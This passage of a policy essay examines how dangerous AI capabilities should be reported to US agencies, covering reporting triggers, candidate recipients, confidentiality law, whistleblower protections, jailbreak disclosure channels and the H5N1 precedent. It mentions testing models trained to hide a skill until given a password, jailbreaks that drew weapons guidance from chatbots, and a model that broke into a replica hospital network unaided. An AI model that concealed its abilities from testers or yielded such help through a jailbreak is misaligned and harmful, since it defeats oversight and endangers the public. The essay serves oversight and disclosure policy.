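The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has measured, such as how often tests catch a dangerous ability. Researchers can estimate this by training a model to hide a known skill until it sees a password, then asking testers who don't know the password to find the skill. If testers found it nine times in ten, there would be a strong case for a trigger based on scores, but if they found it half the time, the stricter "cannot rule out" standard would look much better.

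Trials with people could in principle settle how much help models give, but they would have to be very large. If models really raised the completion rate by a factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to about 9.4%, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about twenty times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial, and nobody will run one that large before every release. Smaller trials could measure progress through the steps, where differences are easier to detect, but somebody would have to decide how much progress is dangerous.

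Governments could also compare the triggers. For a year, the largest developers could keep a confidential record of each model's computing power, scores and forecasts, and note which triggers each model would have set off. Officials could then check the record against what the models turned out to do. Computing power would be a good enough way to choose which developers to watch if every dangerous ability appeared in a model above 10²⁶ operations, but not if several appeared in small models.

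Governments largely decide how much harm a false alarm does. If a report leads to a phone call and another test, *F* is small, and developers should report early and often. If it can lead to another Fable, *F* is enormous for the company, which will look for reasons to wait. This suggests a two-stage trigger. A developer would send officials a short private notice as soon as it could not rule the danger out, and officials would warn hospitals only if an independent second test confirmed the danger. In the invented example, officials would get about 22 notices a year and hospitals about 7 warnings, of which 5 would be right. The second test would still miss about one real danger that the first stage had caught, so officials would have to monitor the unconfirmed notices.

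## Who should receive reports and how they are kept confidential

A two-stage trigger still requires someone to receive the first private notice. Developers will be most guarded with an agency that can punish them, but an agency with no powers may be unable to do much about what they report.

The researchers who proposed a clearinghouse in 2024 wanted its staff to have technical expertise, trusted contacts in companies and agencies, independence from both, and very good security. They found no obvious home for it, but gave reasons for choosing each of four agencies:

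- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already took in reports under Biden's order, and it knew about AI hardware from administering export controls.
- The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had AI expertise and belonged to NIST, which is not a regulator, so companies might worry less about confiding in it.
- CISA already ran a system for sharing cyber threats with companies and other agencies. Its parent department, Homeland Security, also deals with terrorism and disasters, and could hold advisory meetings in private.
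- An Energy Department office had access to classified testing facilities at the national laboratories and links to the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

These are all arguments in favour. Events since then have supplied some against.

### The agencies since 2024

BIS lost its role of receiving reports when Biden's order was revoked. Since the Fable case, a developer that reported to BIS would be giving confidential information to the office best able to take its product off the market.

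CAISI has no such powers, and it already tests leading companies' models. But it answers to the same commerce secretary as BIS, which looked like an advantage in 2024 because BIS would have AI experts close by. Since Fable, a developer may suspect that whatever it tells one office will reach the other.

CAISI also has a small budget. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put it at $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for UK AISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million. The $8 million clearinghouse proposed in 2024 would increase CAISI's spending by between a half and four fifths, depending on which estimate is right.

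CISA has the best contacts among the people who need the warnings, such as those who run hospitals and power companies. But in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) found the agency missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told him that the force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA is also trying to fill its "depleted ranks", Cybersecurity Dive reports. A Democratic committee official said in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* that House Democrats, who take over in January, will try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up cybersecurity hiring.

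The NSA has the most hacking expertise, clearance to handle almost anything a report could contain, and a formal role in deciding which models the June 2026 order covers. It also has the strongest reason to use a new way into networks instead of closing it.

### Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order called for. The order directed the Treasury, the national cyber director, the Defense Department and the NSA to set it up (Rozen and Acharya, 2026, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department now manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein.

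Gold Eagle's staff check reports of software flaws that AI models have found, remove duplicates and decide which flaws need fixing first. They disclose the flaws through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon platform that CISA also uses for ordinary flaw reports.

This process suits flaws much better than capabilities. The model in the replica hospital got in through an outdated program, which may have had a patch for years, so there might be no new flaw to report. The important finding was that the model could do the whole job alone, and none of the functions Wiley Rein describes covers that kind of finding.

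The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes all state-run clearinghouses. It argues that they encourage groupthink about national security, make it easier for companies to capture their regulators, and give the state more visibility into private algorithms and weights. It prefers arrangements such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave defenders direct access to Mythos without waiting for an agency to sort reports. But Anthropic chose which defenders got access, and a hospital outside the project benefited only if a participant happened to fix software the hospital used.

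### The task force and industry bodies

The Super Intelligence Force can get the attention of the president and several agencies at once, but developers have good reason to be careful about what they tell it. Some of its members are regulators, although the force itself is not. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a member, and his agency has taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

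The Justice Department announced a separate AI task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A developer would want a written promise that nobody will use that channel to pass its report to prosecutors.

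The Frontier Model Forum can't prosecute anyone, and its members have already agreed to tell one another about capabilities of concern. However, developers outside the Forum may be unable to use its channel, and the Forum would have to judge its own members' findings. The 2024 researchers saw some advantages in a private coordinator, which could start without a new law and might hire faster. They still preferred a government office because the reports concern national security and would be targets for theft.

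Under the White House accord that six companies signed in September, outside auditors and members of an independent committee might also hear about a dangerous ability early. iDNES.cz reports that, according to the White House, the companies want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are keeping to the accord, besides hiring the auditors. But Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator and sets no deadline for reporting.

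| Recipient | Basis for receiving reports | Expertise and clearance | What it can do | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | No reporting rule in force | AI hardware and export controls | Restrict foreign access to a model | Enforces controls against the companies that would report |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Testing models, on a small budget | Test a model and advise others | Shares a secretary with BIS; needs companies' goodwill |
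| CISA | Voluntary flaw reports | Defending networks, with too few staff | Warn infrastructure operators; direct civilian agencies to fix flaws | Fewer than the others |
| NSA | Its role in the June order's classified test | Hacking; high clearance | Test a model and help decide whether the order covers it | Breaks into foreign networks |
| Gold Eagle | The June order; voluntary | Software flaws | Check flaws and get them to vendors | The Defense Department helps manage it |
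| Super Intelligence Force | No statute | Senior officials rather than testers | Press companies and agencies to act | Members regulate AI companies or buy from them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Agreement among members | Members' own researchers, few of them cleared | Tell other members | Members would judge their own findings |

The least bad arrangement is probably for CAISI to receive the first notice and run the second test, and for CISA to then warn hospitals. Both agencies would need more staff, and a law or written agreement would have to stop CAISI from passing reports to BIS. Neither agency is an obvious place to send a finding about pathogens.

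### A fusion centre for biological threats

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a new body for such findings, an AI Threat Fusion Center that would start with biology. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. She argues that cyberattacks are common and that companies and officials already have ways to discuss them, but that biological attacks are rare, information about them is often highly classified, and no comparable channel exists. A company may therefore find that its model can help design a pathogen without knowing whether anyone is trying to make one, while the officials who do know may never hear about the model.

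Companies would send the centre reports of suspicious users, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not proprietary information or logs that identify ordinary users. Officials would use the centre to share intelligence about real threats with companies. The centre would also run its own classified tests of models. It would not enforce laws or collect foreign intelligence, and nobody could use the companies' threat data to punish them. Companies and agencies would govern the centre together.

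A small group of people with security clearances would do most of the centre's work, because clearances for company staff take a long time and are open only to US citizens. Outsiders could get a one-time briefing on a particular secret. The staff would also write "tear line" versions of their reports for wider distribution, leaving out the most sensitive material. In the biological scenario from 2024, they could use a tear-line version to warn DNA companies that checking orders for resemblance to known pathogens no longer works, without including any designs.

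Hersman also notes that, even with a promise of confidentiality, export-control and nonproliferation laws restrict sharing information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that sends such a finding to the wrong recipient could face civil penalties or criminal liability, so its lawyers may advise against reporting. A formal centre would clarify who may receive what information, but she thinks Congress may have to change the rules. Antitrust law is a smaller problem because the centre could combine anonymised data itself, so competitors would not have to share it with each other.

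She doesn't specify where the centre should be housed. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. She made the proposal in July, before Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. If officials copied the model closely now, the barrier between the centre and the enforcement agencies would depend on Clayton, who works with those agencies every week.

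### What confidentiality has to cover

A capability report can contain several kinds of secret, and each needs its own protection:

| Secret | Who needs it | Main protection | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the model and its safeguards | The coordinator and the testers | A written agreement that limits use and sharing | Binds only the agencies that sign it |
| The dangerous method | The laboratory that checks the finding | Classification | Few defenders have clearance |
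| Commercial secrets | As few people as possible | Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Does nothing against theft |
| The reporter's identity | The coordinator | Removing names before passing the report on | The details may show who could have written it |

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The 2024 researchers relied on its fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information and would protect most of what a company sends. But an academic's method for getting a pathogen design out of a model may be extremely dangerous without being a commercial secret. Officials could classify the method, but then most of the people who have to prepare for it couldn't read it. A better solution is for Congress to explicitly exempt capability reports, whatever they contain and whoever sends them.

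The researchers suggested handling rules of varying strictness for the people who receive a report. A strict option is the legal category Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. Agencies can't release information in this category under freedom-of-information law and mostly can't share it outside government. A looser option is the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses coloured labels to tell recipients how widely they may share information but leaves more to their discretion.

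With tiered access, officials could divide up the replica hospital report by recipient. The coordinator would see all of it. The testers would get the model and the method, but not the name of the person who found the problem. CISA would learn what kinds of network the model can get through and how soon competitors might catch up. Hospitals would get a list of programs to replace and a deadline, and would not need to know that an AI model was involved. They might take the list more seriously if they did know, so officials would have to decide how much to tell them.

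Developers also need to be able to read the rules that protect them. Even the companies that joined discussions of the June order's unpublished framework are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lawyers will hesitate to let a client share secrets without a written copy of the rules.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already put many of these protections into one law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but for a narrower subject. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that describes or identifies a threat, and "defensive measures" against them. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists what companies get in return for sharing them:

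- freedom-of-information laws, federal or local, don't apply to what they share;
- they keep any legal privilege and trade-secret protection;
- they don't face antitrust claims for sharing with one another;
- agencies can use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

Wiley Rein adds that the Act gives some protection from regulatory enforcement.

If the model that can break into hospital systems found a new flaw in a program, the Act would probably cover a report of that flaw. It is less clear whether the Act covers a report saying only that the model can break in unaided, and it would almost certainly not cover a report about a pathogen-design tool. Even for Gold Eagle, Wiley Rein advises companies to check with their lawyers whether the Act covers what they plan to do.

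Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that targeted American telephone networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the group, and information about it went to 80 other countries. The firm advises businesses that want the Act renewed, and some of this cooperation might have happened anyway. Still, the example shows the kind of sharing that legal protection is meant to encourage.

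The Act's future is uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025 and again early in 2026, and Congress revived it in November and February. A stopgap budget then extended it to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. Industry groups told House leaders in July that a lapse would put Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk".

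The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, after a July vote to start debate failed 50–46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In mid-November the Act was still due to expire in December, so a company deciding whether to share something in the new year could not tell which protections it would have. A law on capability reports should therefore not depend on the Act.

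### The November advice on liability

The Super Intelligence Force suggested a quicker form of protection at a meeting on 12 November 2026, where its members discussed relaxing penalties for companies that come forward about cyber incidents. News reports differ about which companies they meant.

Bloomberg reported, according to Shorouk News, that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies should limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer, because their existing standards may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing information.

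In a Reuters story on CNA, a spokesperson said the White House task force wanted critical infrastructure providers to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The story described Emil Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force wants regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI overwhelmed. He quotes a statement referring to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

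Those words describe victims. They fit a hospital whose defences used to be good enough and would also fit an AI company that hackers broke into, which may explain Bloomberg's version, but not a developer whose own model carried out the attack. The advice therefore most likely covers infrastructure operators and other victims, and AI companies only when they are victims themselves. None of the three accounts mentions a developer reporting a dangerous ability before any attack.

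The relief is also limited for those it covers. It is advice, so an agency could ignore it, and a hospital's patients can still sue even if a regulator holds back.

### Candour and accountability

These protections make developers more willing to talk by keeping information from other people. Suppose the developer of the model that can shut down hospitals reports it privately and releases it six months later with safeguards. Criminals get around the safeguards and shut down a real hospital. Injured patients would want to know that the developer had known about the danger, and a court would want the report as evidence. Voters might ask what officials did during the six months. If the report stays secret from all of them, the developer and the agency both avoid questions they ought to answer.

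One remedy is to protect the report but not the facts in it, roughly as Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would. The patients' lawyers could still ask for the original test results and question the engineers who ran the tests. Without this distinction, a company could hide an embarrassing result from them by putting it in a report. The lawyers would still have to find out that the tests took place, which could be hard if only the company and the agency knew about them.

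They would also face unsettled law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether to use the main anti-hacking statute, trade regulation or a new law to hold companies liable when their agents break into computers. Immunity for reports would be a large concession to companies whose liability is already uncertain.

Keeping a report secret is much easier to justify before an attack, when there are no victims to compensate and publishing it would mostly help attackers. After an attack, at least one attacker already has the method, and a victim such as a hospital needs to know what happened to it. Confidentiality could therefore end for victims and courts once an attack occurs, with a judge keeping the most dangerous details sealed.

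The June order's framework doesn't fill this gap. Axios reported in September that it includes no process for companies to report publicly on real incidents that their models cause before release. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). An independent investigator like this might do better if it could read confidential reports, because it could then explain what the developer and the agency had known without publishing the method.

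But a board that investigates attacks would have no reason to look at reports that never led to one. Secrecy for those reports could have an expiry date. Hersman wants her centre to lower the classification of its documents on a schedule, and a clearinghouse could do the same and require officials to justify any extension. Once hospitals had replaced the outdated programs, a short public summary would show how long they had waited for their warning and give criminals little they could use.

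## How independent researchers and evaluators can report

The protections that Congress and the task force have considered mostly suit developers, which have lawyers and contacts in Washington. But people outside a developer's management also discover dangerous abilities. Suppose three people each learn that a model can break into hospital networks unaided. One is a graduate student who tried the public version on a practice network. Another is a consultant the developer hired to test the model before release. The third works on the developer's safety team. All three can report the finding to the same four places, but each has something different to lose.

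| Route | What it accepts from outsiders | Main risk | Who can act on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Jailbreaks, at a few companies | No answer, or an agreement not to tell anyone else | The company, by fixing or restricting the model |
| A government body | Mostly incidents and breaches of the law | Officials may ignore the finding, exploit it or punish the developer | Agencies, and the hospitals they warn |
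| A neutral centre | Flaws in any company's product | The centre may decide that an ability is not a flaw | The companies it contacts |
| The press | Anything newsworthy | The finder may lose a job or face a lawsuit, and criminals can read the story too | Nobody directly, though publicity may move companies and officials |

### Academics and hobbyists

A student who finds a dangerous capability in the public version of a model may be in trouble before she tells anyone. That version refuses dangerous requests, so she probably had to jailbreak it, which breaks the company's terms of use. She has found both a flaw (the jailbreak) and a dangerous capability, but her report will probably go to engineers who deal only with flaws. They can block her prompt and close the case without anyone warning the organizations at risk, such as hospitals.

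Even reporting the jailbreak can be difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite way to report one. Both companies run bounty programmes that pay people for finding jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be lucky enough to be accepted, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. Someone who signs may therefore be unable to tell a government, or another company whose model has the same weakness.

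Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A developer may have a legal reason to ignore such an email, because a record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

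The bounty programmes' terms support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint, although one unanswered email proves little about an industry, and both men find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from the better-paid system they want. A programme that Anthropic runs differently also supports it. After the government's action against Fable, the company opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. Another possible reason is that hospitals can patch their software against a published attack, but there is no equivalent fix to protect people from a published pathogen.

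### Standard reports and safe harbour

Longpre and Appel summarise a broader 2025 proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. It would give the student a standard form for describing the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Developers would offer her a safe harbour, promising not to take legal action unless evidence showed she had broken their rules for researchers. They would also let her report anonymously, and they would pay bounties for a wider range of flaws, not just security faults.

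Longpre and Appel call for a central office, the Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass on her report and decide how long to keep it from the public. Possible recipients include government agencies, developers, app makers and the sites that host models. The center could therefore tell officials about a flaw, but the summary doesn't give it the job of telling them about a capability. The form also asks for a violated policy, as other flaw reports do. The student could name the rule her jailbreak defeated, but that would send the case back to the engineers. The center would need a separate category for capabilities and a named agency to receive those reports.

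The team's later system, FLARE-AI, removes some of the practical obstacles. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymity, and many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed. With FLARE-AI, a reporter can write a report anonymously and send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. The student could submit the hospital finding as a hazard, but FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

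A developer's safe harbour also can't stop prosecutors from charging a researcher. According to GZERO, a 2024 Department of Homeland Security report recommended that people who tell the government about vulnerabilities be protected from prosecution. That would help most where the evidence itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people that possessing or submitting AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may be a crime.

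### Which government offices accept outsiders' findings

None of the government forms open to the student is specifically for capability findings. CISA's form is for security incidents involving any system, but it has at least 18 required fields and doesn't allow anonymous reports. California's emergency office takes reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous channel since late 2025 for people who work with AI developers, but it is for reporting breaches of the AI Act. CERT/CC, a university centre rather than a government agency, also accepts anonymous reports, but its channel is for vulnerabilities.

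Outsiders have reached officials through invitations and personal contacts. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, briefed officials in a government building beside the White House. He brought test tubes holding the unassembled ingredients of a pandemic pathogen, for which a chatbot had supplied the recipe (Hersman and Nelson 2026). Pluribus News reports that the founders of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's dangers, have presented to NIST staff and state lawmakers. A former weapons inspector can get such a meeting much more easily than a student.

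The people at the meeting also have to understand the finding. By the end of Biden's term the White House had a biosecurity team of as many as 30 people, but staffing cuts early in Trump's second term depleted that expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August 2026 the White House was again trying to strengthen its defences against biological attacks.

Some scientists have gone to the press instead. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that experts shared. One scientist asked the newspaper not to name him because he feared professional reprisal. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic denied that the conversations gave enough detail to let someone cause harm. Readers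 can't judge whether that is true because the newspaper sensibly left out the details, which a government laboratory could have checked in private.

### The 2022 drug-discovery case

One unusually well-documented warning began in 2021, when a Swiss government institute invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how people could misuse AI that designs drugs. The institute, Spiez Laboratory, works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

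Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina gave their software a harmful goal instead of a medical one. It proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

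The researchers had no outside developer to warn, since the software was their own and similar programs were freely available. They first reported their findings at the conference, part of a series that government arms-control officials attend (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*). Urbina and Ekins then wrote a paper with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

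They withheld the details of their method from readers but showed them to the journal's reviewers. They also decided not to narrow down the list of molecules and made none of them. In his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. His list of contacts with American officials begins with the White House in March 2022, the month the paper came out. The FBI also called him, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited him to speak that August. He gives no sign that he briefed his own government before March, though some of its officials may have been at the conference.

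How much danger the researchers had found is still debatable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has often failed in real weapons programmes. Brackmann and colleagues add that recipes for older chemical weapons are partly public, and that following them is easier than inventing a new weapon. If so, the research offered weapon makers little extra help, and the publicity may have done more to spread the idea than to prevent its use. Ekins himself later asked whether the work should have been published at all.

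According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the paper recommended a hotline for telling the authorities about lapses, or about anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine. The hotline would cover reports about a dangerous colleague, but it would need a wider remit to cover a discovery like the one in the paper, which was made by well-meaning people who had broken no rule.

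### Contracted evaluators

A consultant hired by a developer can find more than a student can, because the developer may give her a model without safeguards. In return, she normally signs a confidentiality agreement. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. It told him how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a large public transit system by exploiting a security lapse. The company added some safeguards, but he didn't think they were enough, The Star reports. He still wouldn't name the chatbot because of his agreement with the company.

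Relman told the company, which could restrict its own product. The transit system's managers could also have fixed the security lapse, and other developers could have checked their own models for the same ability. The article doesn't mention that anyone warned them, and the agreement would have made warning them risky if that meant identifying the company.

Non-disclosure agreements can hide embarrassing results, but they also protect trade secrets and dangerous methods, and few developers would hand over an unrestricted model without one. A narrow exception for notifying governments would keep most of that protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements for jailbreak programmes to include such an exception, and a contract for testing an unreleased model could do the same. The clause should name the office to notify, so that the consultant knows which disclosure her contract allows.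 Anthropic's draft bill would go further and require registered evaluators to report imminent risks.

Evaluators also depend on developers for future work. An evaluator who tells the government something her client wanted to keep quiet may never get another contract, even if her current one allowed the disclosure. A legal duty to report reduces this problem, because a developer gains little by replacing one evaluator with another who must report the same things.

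### Employees

Safety team members have the best evidence and perhaps the most to lose by reporting it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks in question weren't illegal.

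Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues with their own concerns may keep quiet.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars company rules that prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

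The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The member of the safety team would qualify, but a programmer who found the same result by chance probably would not, and neither would the consultant. The law also gives no special protection to someone who goes to the press.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the House bills, it will lapse in January if it hasn't passed.

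State protection for employees may change too. According to Representative Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would "federalize" California's frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Employees in California would then depend on whatever Congress put in its place.

Both the state law and the federal bill are better suited to complaints than to capability reports. The federal bill covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal a company's technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Suppose the developer of the hospital-breaking model has secured it and broken no law, and an employee tells CISA about it so that hospitals can prepare for a similar model from another company. She is not accusing her employer of anything, so a lawyer could argue that neither text clearly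 protects her. Congress could fix this by protecting good-faith reports to a named agency about a dangerous capability, whether or not the developer had done anything wrong.

### Whom to tell first

If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the student has a good reason to tell the developer first, because only the developer can restrict the model the same day. The developer's engineers may also find that she has misread her result. The Fable case shows how much a disputed finding can harm a company once officials have it.

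The argument for telling the government first is that a developer can bury the report, even when the researcher has good contacts there. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for many leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that these developers listen but dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

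If an open-weight model is already public, researchers should report a dangerous capability to the government first, because the developer can't recall the copies. The developer can improve its next model, but hospitals shouldn't have to wait for that. Before the weights are public, the order matters because a quick message to the developer might persuade it not to publish them.

Telling the developer and the government at the same time avoids having to choose between them but increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 4% for two recipients, 18% for ten and 45% for thirty. Telling one developer and one agency therefore adds little risk. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could add much more, because it would notify every affected developer and the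 relevant government bodies together.

The student could reduce the risk further by sending the developer and the agency different messages. The developer would get her prompt and records so that it could reproduce the result. The agency would get only the model's name, a description of what it did and a deadline for the developer's reply. If the deadline passed without a reply, she would give the method to the agency's testers. She should also tell both whether she plans to publish, because recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this affects which reports they handle first. Only two of the 12 systems include a question about this.

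## What the oversight of dangerous biology research shows

Biologists had to decide what to tell the authorities, and when, long before anyone tested chatbots for hacking skills. The United States has had rules for "dual-use research of concern" since 2012. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) defines it as life-science research that scientists can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply. The misuse must pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences, to interests such as public health, agriculture or national security.

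The closest working precedent for capability reports is the set of obligations on a virologist who makes a virus more contagious to learn how pandemics begin. She is in much the same position as the tester who let a model act freely in the replica hospital. She broke no rule and got the result she was looking for, but that result could hurt people with no connection to her laboratory.

### The H5N1 experiments

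In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 seldom spreads from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. A version that spread easily among people could have caused a severe pandemic.

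Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. Both teams had written papers, his for *Science* and Kawaoka's for *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read them. On 20 December the government announced the board's advice to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board could not order this. The journals' editors were willing to consider it if officials set up a way to get the missing details to the scientists and health agencies that needed them, but officials never did.

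Opinion then moved towards full publication. On 30 December Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins, whose agency had helped pay for the work, defended it in the Washington Post as "a flu risk worth taking". In January flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

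The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. In his, Fouchier made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board also received a classified briefing. Its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that outcome. The health secretary agreed on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he had obtained an export licence from the Dutch government.

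Whether the board was right the first time or the second, it came in too late to do much. The viruses already existed, people at a conference had heard about one of them, and many people had seen drafts of the papers. The board could no longer suggest a safer experiment and could only advise on how much to publish. Without a way to share details selectively, the choice was between telling everyone and telling almost no one. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such experiments, complains that nobody weighed their risks against their benefits beforehand, and that NIH's leaders defended them in public before other scientists could read the papers. He adds that a formal study of the risks came only after the controversy.

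This order of events is normal for AI, because a company usually learns what a model can do after training it. A developer still has more options than the flu researchers did, since it can keep the model off the market. But if it wants to warn hospitals without publishing the method, somebody must already have decided who will receive which details. In the H5N1 dispute, four months passed between the board's first advice and the health secretary's decision, and that was not long enough to create a channel for sharing such details.

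### Flagging the work before it starts

The government issued its first dual-use policy on the day the board began its second review. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) told agencies to search the research they funded or conducted for projects that involved any of 15 agents and toxins. These include the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox viruses and highly pathogenic bird flu. A project needed a closer look if it could also be expected to have any of seven effects:

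- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
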